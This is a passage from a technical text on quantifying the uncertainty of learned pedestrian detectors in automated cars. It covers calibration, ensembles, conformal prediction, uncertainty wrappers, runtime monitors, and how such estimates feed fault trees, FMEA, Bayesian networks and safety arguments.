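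The argument is convincing for the hidden pedestrian but less so for the wheelchair user. A programmer could also forget wheelchair users, but a reviewer might notice a rule in the code that applies only to people on foot. Nobody can find the corresponding gap by reading a network's weights. Machine learning therefore makes it harder to check whether anyone considered wheelchair users, even though the need to consider them comes from the open world.

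### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Machine-learning researchers have begun to question the aleatoric-epistemic split. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argued that researchers often failed to define uncertainty or its causes clearly and consistently. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and call the usual view incoherent. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for several different quantities, including the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions with unlimited training data. These quantities can differ because a model's predictions may not match the world however much data it receives.

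Bensalem and colleagues count the approximation error as epistemic because better engineering can reduce it. More data alone cannot, since even the best weights leave that error in place. In the invented 5 percent example, aleatoric uncertainty accounts for 3.5 percent of images if it means whatever more data leaves behind, but 2.5 percent if it means only the Bayes error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accordingly calls uncertainty irreducible only within a chosen class of models.

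Measuring the two kinds separately is also difficult. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, reports that methods meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty recognised unfamiliar inputs, supposedly an epistemic task, about as well as methods designed for epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic methods predicted disagreement between human labellers as well as the aleatoric ones did. The paper concludes that nobody can split the two exactly. Engineers therefore have reason to be wary of a component that reports separate figures for each.

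*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues against defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces. In its example, someone flips a fair coin once and hides the result. Every observation at place 0 is a fresh, unrelated coin flip, while every observation at place 1 shows the hidden coin. If all the training data come from place 0, a model can only guess what place 1 shows, though one observation from place 1 would settle it. This uncertainty is purely a lack of knowledge, so it should be epistemic, yet no amount of additional data from place 0 would reduce it.

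Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can reduce and a part that requires a different source. The proof concerns an artificial case, but the division fits the example of the wheelchair user well. If the developers collected their images on motorways, and one image in a million showed a wheelchair user, another 100,000 images would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. An afternoon of filming outside a rehabilitation clinic would provide hundreds of images of wheelchair users, though they might all show the same few people.

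The old distinction still helps developers decide where to spend their money, and Bickford Smith and colleagues still ask how much new data would reduce a model's uncertainty. They tie their measure of uncertainty to the decision that depends on the prediction and to the consequences of getting it wrong. For emergency braking, missing a person is far worse than slowing down for glare, so developers might reasonably buy a radar before filming another thousand ordinary pedestrians at noon.

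## How a component estimates its own uncertainty

A failure probability of 0.0038 describes how a detector performs on average in region A, but a car has to react to the image in front of it. For that it needs a figure for how likely this particular output is to be wrong. Engineers have several ways to produce one:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | One image | A score between 0 and 1 for each label | None |
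| Ensemble | The image, run through several separately trained networks | An average score and the spread between networks | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The image, run several times through one network with random units switched off | An average score and the spread between runs | None |
| Conformal prediction | The scores, plus a few hundred labelled examples | A set of possible labels | The set contains the right label in, say, 90 percent of cases on average |
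| Uncertainty wrapper | Measurements such as rain and distance, plus test results for the detector | An upper limit on the probability of an error | The limit holds with a chosen confidence, in conditions like those of the test |

### Softmax scores and calibration

A network that chooses between labels uses the softmax formula to turn its logits into scores that add up to 1. Language models use the same formula to choose their next token. If the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background" are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

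The formula would produce numbers that look like probabilities even from the logits of an untrained network. Training also tends to make the top score too high. The penalty keeps falling as the score for the right label approaches 1, so training continues to raise that score even after the network classifies every training example correctly. And because the scores have to add up to 1, a network with only these three labels must divide the whole score among them even when the image shows a moose.

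Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a confidence of 90 percent, and 850 of them are right. The observed share is 85 percent, so the detector is overconfident by five percentage points. To get one figure for all confidence levels, engineers sort the detections into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

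$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. If the detector also gives 4,000 detections a confidence of 99 percent, and 3,920 of those (98 percent) are right, the calibration error is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$ percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can achieve perfect calibration by attaching the same overall rate to every output. If 97 percent of a detector's reports are right and it labels every report "97 percent", the car can't use the scores to tell which reports are more likely to be wrong. Calibration error also covers only the objects that the detector reports, so it doesn't count a pedestrian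 the detector misses.

If the detector were well calibrated, about 31 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.31, the score it gave the person in the dark coat, would be of real people. The tracker discards every detection with that score, including the correct ones.

After training, developers can correct miscalibrated scores using labelled examples that the network has not seen. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which developers choose to make the scores fit those examples. Dividing by 2 changes the three scores above to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which lowers the network's confidence but keeps the order the same. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, replaces each score with the share of correct outputs that developers observed at similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never leads to a lower share.

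### Running several networks, or one network several times

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data with different seeds. Each network scores the image, and the program averages the scores. If five detectors score a person at 0.31, 0.62, 0.18, 0.55 and 0.44, the average is 0.42. The wide spread is itself a warning, which engineers usually take as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

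In the earlier example, 60 of 100 retrained detectors found the person in the dark coat. Five detectors drawn at random from such a population would all agree with probability $0.6^5 + 0.4^5$, or about 9 percent. In the other 91 percent of cases, the disagreement would alert the car, even if most of the five missed the person.

An ensemble multiplies the computing time. If each network takes 25 milliseconds per image, five networks running one after another need 125 milliseconds, but a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. With Monte Carlo dropout, developers leave dropout on after training. The program runs the same image through one network several times and computes the average and spread of the outputs, as with an ensemble. This saves memory because it needs only one set of weights, but it doesn't save time because every run is a full computation. It also makes the component non-deterministic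 in the strict sense, unless the developers fix the seed. Developers accept different outputs for the same input because their spread indicates how uncertain the network is.

Neither method guarantees an accurate estimate, because neither compares its estimate with the true error rate. The average of five overconfident networks, for example, can still be overconfident.

### Calibration under changed conditions

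Ovadia and colleagues tested how reliable such estimates remain when the input changes. They trained networks on ImageNet and altered the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered photographs, but its calibration error grew considerably as the alterations became stronger. Ensembles remained the most reliable. A single network with twice as many filters did worse, so the ensembles' advantage did not come only from having more weights. On smaller images, an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a much larger one.

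A recent comparison on driving data came to a different result. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, studied detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around ten kinds of object in nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They used 40 percent of the validation data to correct the scores and the rest to test them, then repeated the test on data with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels. The table shows calibration errors, as medians over the alterations for Ovadia and colleagues and as averages for the camera detector of Beemelmanns and colleagues:

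| Method | Altered photographs (Ovadia and colleagues) | Normal driving data (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | Corrupted driving data (Beemelmanns and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | 10.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3% | 9.5% | not reported |
| Ensemble | 3.2% | 9.1% | not reported |
| Isotonic regression | not tested | 3.0% | 7.4% |

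On the driving data, ensembles and dropout gave slightly worse uncertainty estimates than the unmodified detector and made it less accurate. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that merges the results. Averaging is easy on ImageNet, where each photograph gets one label, but a detector outputs many boxes, and the program must first work out which boxes from different networks belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, it merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers.

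The second study gives no results for ensembles on corrupted data, so it doesn't contradict the first on changed conditions. But the two studies show that a method's success on photographs is a poor guide to how well it will work in a pedestrian detector. The best corrections in the driving study also needed a separate fit for each kind of object. With one fit for all ten kinds, isotonic regression reduced the error on corrupted data only from 13.0 to 12.0 percent.

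### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any score, good or bad, into a set of labels with a guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure. For a target of 90 percent and 500 labelled image regions that played no part in training, it works like this:

1. For each region, subtract the softmax score of the right label from 1. The result is large when the network is badly wrong.
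2. Sort the 500 results and take the 451st smallest, which is 90 percent of 501, rounded up. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. For a new region, output every label with a score of at least $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$.

If the component scores the person in the dark coat 0.31 for "pedestrian", 0.05 for "cyclist" and 0.64 for "background", the output is the set "pedestrian or background", so the car's software still treats a person as possible. A clear view of someone at noon scores 0.97 for "pedestrian", and the output is that single label.

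For a target of $1-\alpha$ and $n$ labelled examples, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right label}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If the new region comes from the same distribution as the 500 others, its result from step 1 is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, just over 90 percent. This holds regardless of the network's quality, but a useless network produces sets too large to be helpful.

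The 90 percent is an average, and averages can mislead. Suppose that 5 percent of cases occur in rain at night, as in region B, and that the set contains the right label in 91.6 percent of the other cases but only 60 percent of these. The overall figure is

$$0.95 \times 91.6\% + 0.05 \times 60\% \approx 90\%$$

so the guarantee holds. Yet in 1,000 cases, 20 of the 100 errors fall in the 50 cases from rainy nights. Engineers can treat rainy nights as a group of their own and repeat the procedure for it, provided that they have enough examples and the car can recognise the condition. They can't extend this to every possible input. Angelopoulos and Bates report that a guarantee of 90 percent for each individual input is impossible in general.

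The guarantee also averages over all the sets of labelled examples that engineers might have collected. With 1,000 examples, the true figure for one calibrated model typically lies between 88 and 92 percent. A car maker ships one model, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for a single predictor.

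The ranking argument fails when new cases come from a different distribution, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the coverage guarantee may then be lost. If the car in the example moves to a place where 40 percent of cases occur in rain at night, coverage falls to about 79 percent, even though the car is unchanged.

### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and his colleague Sembach proposed another method with a guarantee in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). The wrapper leaves the detector unchanged and treats it as a black box. It estimates the probability of an error mainly from the circumstances, such as rain, sun angle or a dirty lens, following the division into model fit, data quality and scope that Kläs had described earlier. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how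 engineers build one:

1. They run the detector on labelled images and record, for each image, the circumstances and whether the output was right.
2. From these records, an algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the person more than 11 metres away?" Each path ends in a leaf, a group of images with similar error rates.
3. The engineers run new, representative images through the tree and count the errors in each leaf.
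4. They turn each count into an upper limit at a chosen confidence level.
5. A separate scope model checks whether the car is somewhere the detector was never meant to work, for instance by comparing its GPS position with the approved region.

On the road, the wrapper only has to find the right leaf and report that leaf's limit, adjusted for the chance that the car is out of scope.

The limit depends heavily on the number of images in the leaf. 200 independent images without an error give an upper limit of 3.4 percent at 99.9 percent confidence, by the same calculation as for failure-free tests. Engineers need about 956 such images to claim less than 0.72 percent at the same confidence.

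A tree of this kind is easy to read, but its estimates can jump at its boundaries. Gerber and colleagues used about two million data points from a driving simulator to build a wrapper for a pedestrian detector. In one of their examples, the estimated probability of an error is 16 percent for a person 11.450 metres away and 43 percent for the same person at 11.451 metres. They tried five other methods, all of which gave smoother estimates, but the results were harder to interpret and took longer to compute.

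In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a wrapper on traffic signs. Their data came from 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a sign. They added nine simulated problems, including rain, darkness and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records. The network misread 7.9 percent of the images. When a program took a majority vote over the images seen so far, the error rate fell to 5.6 percent on average and to 3.7 percent by the tenth image.

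The wrapper then estimated how far to trust each vote, using features such as the share of images that agreed with it. For 65.9 percent of cases, it could state an error probability of at most 0.72 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. A simpler method, tested for comparison, multiplied the error probabilities of successive images. With two images at 10 percent each, multiplication gives 1 percent, and with ten images it gives one in ten billion. The multiplied estimates were far too low because fog or dirt that spoils one image usually spoils the next.

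The 0.72 percent applies only to images within the intended scope, because all the test images lay within it and Groß and colleagues left out the scope check. The calibration images also came from only 392 series, each in 28 simulated variants, so a limit that treats the images as independent is tighter than the evidence allows.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), written by the wrapper's developers, compares the wrapper with its main alternative, conformal prediction. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single outputs, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of labels, a combination of the two methods adapted best to easy and difficult inputs.

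### What the car does with the estimate

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes three ways a car can respond to high uncertainty. It can make a controlled stop, switch to a backup such as a second model or a simple hand-written controller, or enter a reduced mode in which it slows down, keeps a greater distance and alerts the driver. For a pedestrian detector, slowing down is often the most useful response because the camera can capture more images before the car has to brake. Alerting the driver helps only if the driver is watching the road, and the operator in the Tempe crash was not watching it.

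Somebody has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a response. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is ahead, $C_m$ the harm from ignoring a real person, and $C_f$ the harm from reacting to nothing. Reacting is better when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if a needless reaction is as harmful as ignoring a pedestrian. If ignoring a pedestrian is 99 times worse than slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down once the probability of a pedestrian reaches 1 percent. Emergency braking needs a higher threshold because the driver behind may run into the car. With two thresholds, the score of 0.31 for the dark coat could have made the car slow down without an emergency stop. But these thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the component outputs 1 percent when the true probability is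 10 percent, the car reacts too late.

Low thresholds also cause many false alarms. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the failures in region A from 38 to 20 per 10,000 encounters, but raises the rate of needless slowdowns from one every 500 hours to one every 20. At one encounter per 100 hours, 10,000 encounters take a million hours of driving. In that time the car avoids 18 failures but makes 48,000 extra slowdowns, or about 2,700 for each failure avoided. That may be acceptable if the slowdowns are gentle, but drivers who find them annoying may switch the function off. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available.

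Yang and Wang tested a threshold with a pedestrian detector in a simulator. Their monitor raised an alarm unless the detector's confidence in any pedestrian within 30 metres stayed above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. In 100 ordinary scenarios it raised no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. The researchers defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checked, which makes the high share less surprising. In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a person as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

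This monitor outputs yes or no. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that most monitors do the same instead of estimating a probability of failure, and that the car may also be unsure of its circumstances, such as whether it is raining. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) aim for a graded estimate in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. For a self-parking car, they combine the current conditions with the uncertainty from the model and the data to calculate the expected performance of object detection and its variance.

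Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the uncertainty estimate to block actions. They use labelled data to calculate a range for each error rate of the perception component. A program called a shield uses these ranges and the observations so far to calculate which situations the system could be in, and blocks any action that might be too dangerous in at least one of them. The shield guarantees a minimum level of safety, but only for a limited number of steps and only if the true error rates lie within the ranges.

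### Estimates on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers fit all of these estimates to data, as they do the detector, so the estimates may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs. The wheelchair user who crosses the road at noon is a difficult case for every method. The softmax score is only 0.2. The networks in an ensemble all learned from images without wheelchair users, so they may all miss the person and agree. If the calibration images contain no wheelchair users either, conformal prediction cannot correct for the error. The wrapper may do worst, because in bright, dry weather at short distance it picks the leaf with the lowest error rate.

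When Ovadia and colleagues gave networks trained on handwritten digits a set of images that contained no digits, most methods assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

One response is to measure how familiar an input is. Beemelmanns and colleagues recorded the network's internal values for objects it had detected correctly in training, and modelled how common such values are. When a new object produces rare values, their method adjusts the confidence. On corrupted camera data, this reduced the calibration error of isotonic regression only from 7.4 to 7.2 percent. The gain was larger when they trained and calibrated the detector on drives in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 percent. The check took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, which would increase the example detector's time per image from 25 to 34 milliseconds, just too slow for 30 images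 a second. A simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds and was almost as good. Fraunhofer IESE, where Kläs works, has tried a related check on traffic signs and person detection, using statistical distance measures.

A familiarity check is itself a fitted model, and this one relies on internal values from the network it checks. If the network produces the same values for a wheelchair user as for an empty road, the check will not flag anything unusual.

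The wrapper doesn't depend on the network's internal values. A rain sensor still works when the detector misreads the image, and a GPS receiver can detect that the car has left Germany. Engineers can also read a tree with a few dozen leaves and test each leaf, which they can't do with millions of weights. But the wrapper can only account for conditions that someone thought to measure, such as rain and location, and it has no sensor for wheelchairs.

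A second kind of sensor seems more promising than a better uncertainty estimate from the camera for handling conditions that nobody listed. For example, the radar could stop the car for an unforeseen moose. The radar also needs a threshold, with the same compromise between missing people and braking needlessly.

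## How uncertainty enters fault trees, failure-mode tables and safety arguments

If a car has a radar as well as a camera, a pedestrian is in danger only when both sensors miss them. Before a car maker relies on this, its engineers usually list the ways each part can fail, calculate how often the failures coincide, and argue from the results that the car is safe enough. Engineers developed these methods for parts such as motors and relays, which fail in a few known ways at known rates, so applying them to a learned component is difficult at every step.

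### What to list as a failure mode

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table in which engineers record how each part can fail and how that affects the system. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a US military procedure of 1949 and reproduces an example row for the motor of a car window. The cause is that the part holding the motor's brushes bends. The failure mode is that the motor's switching system sometimes connects the wrong coils, and the effect is that the motor turns too slowly and weakly. The row gives this effect a severity of 6.

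Engineers can fill in such a row because they know how a brush holder can bend. Younus and colleagues report that the method becomes speculative for new technology with no history of failures.

The obvious failure modes of a pedestrian detector are missing a person, reporting one who isn't there, and putting a real person in the wrong place. But "misses a person" includes misses involving glare, dark coats and wheelchair users, which need different remedies. A table that listed every combination of circumstances would be unmanageable. Ten circumstances, such as light, rain and distance, with three levels each would give 59,049 rows, and the table would still omit any circumstance that nobody thought of.

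Smith and colleagues suggest classifying a component's hazardous outputs by two properties, whether engineers expected the performance and whether the output was accurate. This gives four hazard contribution modes, which they illustrate with these examples:

| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | A lane-keeping system correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply, and the car follows them | Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for make a lane boundary seem too far away, and the car leaves its lane |
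| Unexpected performance | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid another aircraft, as it learned to do in training, although the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

An ordinary FMEA could easily omit the two accurate outputs, because nothing has failed. Smith and colleagues include them by setting three separate limits: one for which outputs count as accurate, one for which meet the requirement, and one for which are safe for the whole system. Suppose developers call a distance estimate accurate if it is within 2 metres of the truth. A car that needs 13.8 metres to stop is set to start braking 15 metres from a person, which leaves 1.2 metres to spare. If the detector places the person 1.5 metres too far away, its output still counts as accurate, but the car brakes too late.

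Conversely, some failures are harmless, such as mistaking a moose for a horse when the car would brake for either. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend using their modes alongside FMEA rather than in place of it.

The missed pedestrian in their table closely resembles the person in the dark coat. They call the miss unexpected because the detector had performed well on average during validation and the developers had not anticipated this situation. The category depends partly on what the developers knew. If they had measured a high miss rate for dark coats at dusk and released the detector anyway, the same miss would have been expected.

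The category also affects the remedy. Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent expected problems through better data, training and tests. For unexpected ones, they rely more on monitoring during operation, recovery mechanisms and diverse backups. They do not claim their scheme is complete, and note that it could also apply to hand-written software whose behaviour is hard to specify.

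The four modes are categories, so engineers still have to name concrete failures. Pan and colleagues offer a more specific table with twelve failure modes of AI systems. Several concern language-model agents, which can act on corrupted memories or exceed their permissions, but drift also applies to a pedestrian detector. The middle column below paraphrases their general entry, and the right-hand column fills it in for the detector:

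| Column | General entry | Entry for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The inputs, or their relation to the right answer, change | More people cross at dusk in dark coats than in the training data |
| Level | 1, a technical component | 1 |
| Typical causes | New users, sensors, policies or data collections | Winter clothing, earlier sunsets, a move to a new region |
| Detection signals | Shifts in the network's internal values, errors on selected check cases, worse results although the inputs look stable | Unfamiliar internal values, and misses in recently recorded dusk scenes |
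| Engineering controls | Monitoring, targeted re-evaluation, more cautious use | Weekly checks, new tests at dusk, lower speed after sunset |

A frozen detector with a repeatable computation gives the same outputs for the same stored scenes every week, so a fixed set of check cases would never reveal the drift. Engineers have to keep adding recent scenes. The summary table by Pan and colleagues also lacks columns for the effect on the car and its severity, which engineers need to add.

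### What number to enter in a fault tree

A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to avoid, the top event, and traces it down to basic events that they do not break down further. Gates connect the events. An OR gate requires at least one of the events below it to happen, and an AND gate requires all of them. To calculate the probability of the top event, engineers enter a probability for each basic event. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) points out that this method assumes these probabilities are known precisely.

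Gansch and Adee name two more limitations. Fault trees deal with failures, so they can't easily include a part whose normal performance is not good enough. The basic method also treats the relation between cause and effect as certain, whereas a dark coat only makes a missed detection more likely.

For the car with two sensors, the top event is that both miss a pedestrian in the car's path. An AND gate combines the detector's miss with the radar's. The detector's probability of missing a pedestrian is 0.0038 in region A and 0.0132 in region B, because the traffic differs. If the engineers don't know where customers will drive, they can only say that the value lies between these figures. Suppose the radar's probability of a miss is 0.01 in both regions.

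If the misses are independent, the engineers can multiply the two probabilities. If they know nothing about the dependence, they can only give limits:

$$\max(0,\; p_d + p_r - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(p_d,\; p_r)$$

Here $p_d$ is the detector's probability of a miss and $p_r$ is the radar's. The probability that both sensors miss a person cannot exceed the smaller of these, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit is zero in this example, because the two sensors might never miss the same person.

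| Assumption | Region A, detector at 0.0038 | Region B, detector at 0.0132 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.000038 | 0.000132 |
| Worst possible dependence | 0.0038 | 0.01 |
| Worst case divided by independent case | 100 | 76 |

A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year, with one encounter per 100 hours, have 4 million encounters a year. With all of them driving in region A, there would be about 150 double misses a year if the misses were independent and 15,200 in the worst case.

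The result calculated under independence changes by a factor of 3.5 when the region is unknown, but by a factor of up to 100 when the dependence is unknown. An engineering team could therefore narrow the detector's interval and still have no useful figure for the car.

The worst case is unlikely, because a radar does not need light and a dark coat should not affect it. But even a small overlap has a large effect. If the sensors fail independently, the radar misses only one in 100 of the people the detector misses. If it misses ten in 100 of them, perhaps because heavy rain affects both sensors, the probability in region A rises from 0.000038 to 0.00038. Pan and colleagues advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of components unless they have support for independence under the conditions in question. Their advice is for groups of AI agents, but the arithmetic is the same for two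 sensors.

Engineers can test for dependence by checking whether the radar found the people the detector missed. If the radar found the person in all of 29 such encounters, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten of the people the detector misses. In region A, they would need about 7,600 encounters to collect 29 detector misses.

Some methods accept imprecise probabilities as inputs. In a fuzzy fault tree, engineers enter a range of values for each basic event and grade how plausible each value is. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* develops fast calculations that rely on coherence, the property that the failure of a basic event never makes the top event less likely. Coherence also explains why entering the ends of the detector's interval in the simpler calculation above gives the ends of the result.

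A learned component can violate this property. A flipped bit that makes the detector report pedestrians everywhere is a failure, but it makes a missed pedestrian less likely. Engineers can avoid the problem by putting missed and false detections in separate trees.

### Bayesian networks and evidence theory

If rain at night makes both sensors miss people, the engineers can include the rain in the model. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity, and arrows show which quantities directly influence others. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of the nodes that point to it. In the example, the driving conditions $C$ influence the detector's result $D$ and the radar's result $R$:

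$$P(C, D, R) = P(C)\,P(D \mid C)\,P(R \mid C)$$

In region A, the detector misses 0.001 of people by day, 0.01 on dry nights and 0.2 on rainy nights, and these conditions make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of encounters. Suppose the radar misses 0.2 of people on rainy nights and 0.0081 otherwise, which gives the same average of 0.01 as before. If the misses are independent within each condition, the probability that both sensors miss is

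$$0.9 \times 0.001 \times 0.0081 \;+\; 0.09 \times 0.01 \times 0.0081 \;+\; 0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \;\approx\; 0.0004$$

This is about eleven times the figure for independent misses, although neither sensor's average miss rate has changed. Engineers can also use the network to infer the likely conditions behind a failure. If both sensors have missed someone, the probability that it was a rainy night is about 96 percent, so tests in rain are the most urgent.

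*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees, so engineers can turn any fault tree into a network and then add dependencies. Other work extends the trees themselves. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025), for example, generalises a method for trees whose basic events depend on one another.

A Bayesian network still requires a probability in every cell of its tables. An engineer who has never tested the radar in heavy rain has to enter one, and 0.2 looks the same whether it comes from 10,000 tests or a guess. Gansch and Adee therefore propose combining Bayesian networks with evidence theory, which lets engineers leave part of the probability unassigned.

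For the detector in an unknown region, the engineers could assign the following weights:

- 0.0038 to "miss", because the miss rate is at least this high in both regions.
- 0.9868 to "detection", because the detection rate is at least this high in both regions.
- The remaining 0.0094 to "miss or detection", because the engineers do not know which applies.

Evidence theory then gives two figures for a miss. The belief, 0.0038, includes only the weight that definitely supports a miss. The plausibility, 0.0132, also includes the weight compatible with one. If better knowledge of the traffic lets the engineers reassign the undecided weight, the two figures move closer together.

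When the engineers combine these weights with the radar's probability of 0.01, they get a belief of 0.000038 and a plausibility of 0.000132 that both sensors miss. This interval is the same as in the fault tree and still assumes independent misses. Evidence theory helps only with the gaps in knowledge that engineers acknowledge. If they are also unsure how far the misses depend on each other, they have to leave weight undecided for that too, and the interval may become too wide to support a decision.

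Researchers at Bosch have applied Bayesian networks to real sensor data, using ordinary probabilities rather than evidence theory. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, studied a car with four laser scanners on its roof and a neural network that processed their data. Two experts drew a network with seven nodes, including weather, road condition, reflections and whether something hid part of the object. The researchers estimated the probabilities from about 20,000 recorded instances, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. They divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and fitted a separate network to each cell.

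The system detected objects better near the car, and it missed slightly more objects in front and on the right than elsewhere. Engineers can use a map of these differences to decide where to test next or where a second sensor would help most.

The data were thin for this purpose. The analysed area would contain 140 such cells, so each would have about 140 instances on average, spread over all combinations of weather, road and visibility. Each probability was estimated as a simple share of the recorded cases. If a combination occurred twice in a cell and the system missed one object, the estimate is 50 percent, with no indication that it comes from only two cases, which evidence theory could have provided.

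The experts also had to name the conditions in advance. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) combines a Bayesian network with statistical tests that pick out relevant scenes, to help find triggering conditions that nobody had listed.

### Confidence in a safety argument

An assurance argument connects a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe", to test results and other evidence through a series of smaller claims. Engineers often draw it as a diagram. Smith and colleagues provide a template for outputs that are accurate but hazardous. Engineers using it must show that each output is harmless when accurate, or that another part of the system blocks it when it crosses the safety limit. They must also show that they have dealt with each known cause.

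Such an argument can contain two different probabilities, the claimed probability of failure (for example, at most 0.001 per encounter) and the confidence that this claim is true. More testing can raise the confidence without improving the detector. Retraining can lower the confidence even if it improves the detector, because engineers have not yet tested the new version.

Suppose the claim of 0.001 depends on three smaller claims. The engineers are 95 percent confident that they ran enough tests, 90 percent confident that the test encounters resemble real traffic, and 95 percent confident that the labels are right. If these claims are independent, the confidence that all three hold is $0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95$, or about 81 percent. If nothing is known about their dependence, it lies between 80 and 90 percent. Dependence matters far less here than in the fault tree, because even in the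 worst case the doubts of 5, 10 and 5 percent add up to only 20 percent, whereas the fault tree multiplies two small probabilities and relies on independence to justify the tiny product.

The remaining doubt can still outweigh the claimed figure. Take a confidence of 80 percent, and suppose that the detector fails with probability 0.001 if the claim is true and 0.0132 if it is false. The average is then

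$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.0132 = 0.00344$$

and more than three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. If the developers made the claim ten times stricter without raising their confidence, the average would fall only to 0.0027. They would gain more by checking whether their test encounters resemble real traffic.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) treats confidence in a safety argument as something that changes after release. It uses the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and objective data supports the evidence. Evidence is always finite, so nobody can be completely sure that an argument is valid. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up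 to 1. An engineer with no evidence about a claim assigns the full 1 to uncertainty, while one with equally strong evidence for and against it divides most of the 1 between belief and disbelief. An ordinary probability would be 50 percent in both cases.

Researchers still disagree about how to calculate confidence in a safety argument. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) cites criticism of the methods going back at least to a 2017 investigation by Graydon and Holloway, and examines how the methods scale to larger arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) addresses the more basic question of what confidence in a whole argument means when engineers calculate it from confidence in its parts.

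### From a vehicle target to requirements for the component

Engineers also need requirements that developers can test. ISO devotes part of ISO/PAS 8800 to refining requirements "to manage uncertainty". According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the recommended sources include the component's functions, the safety requirements passed down to it from the vehicle level, the definition of its inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

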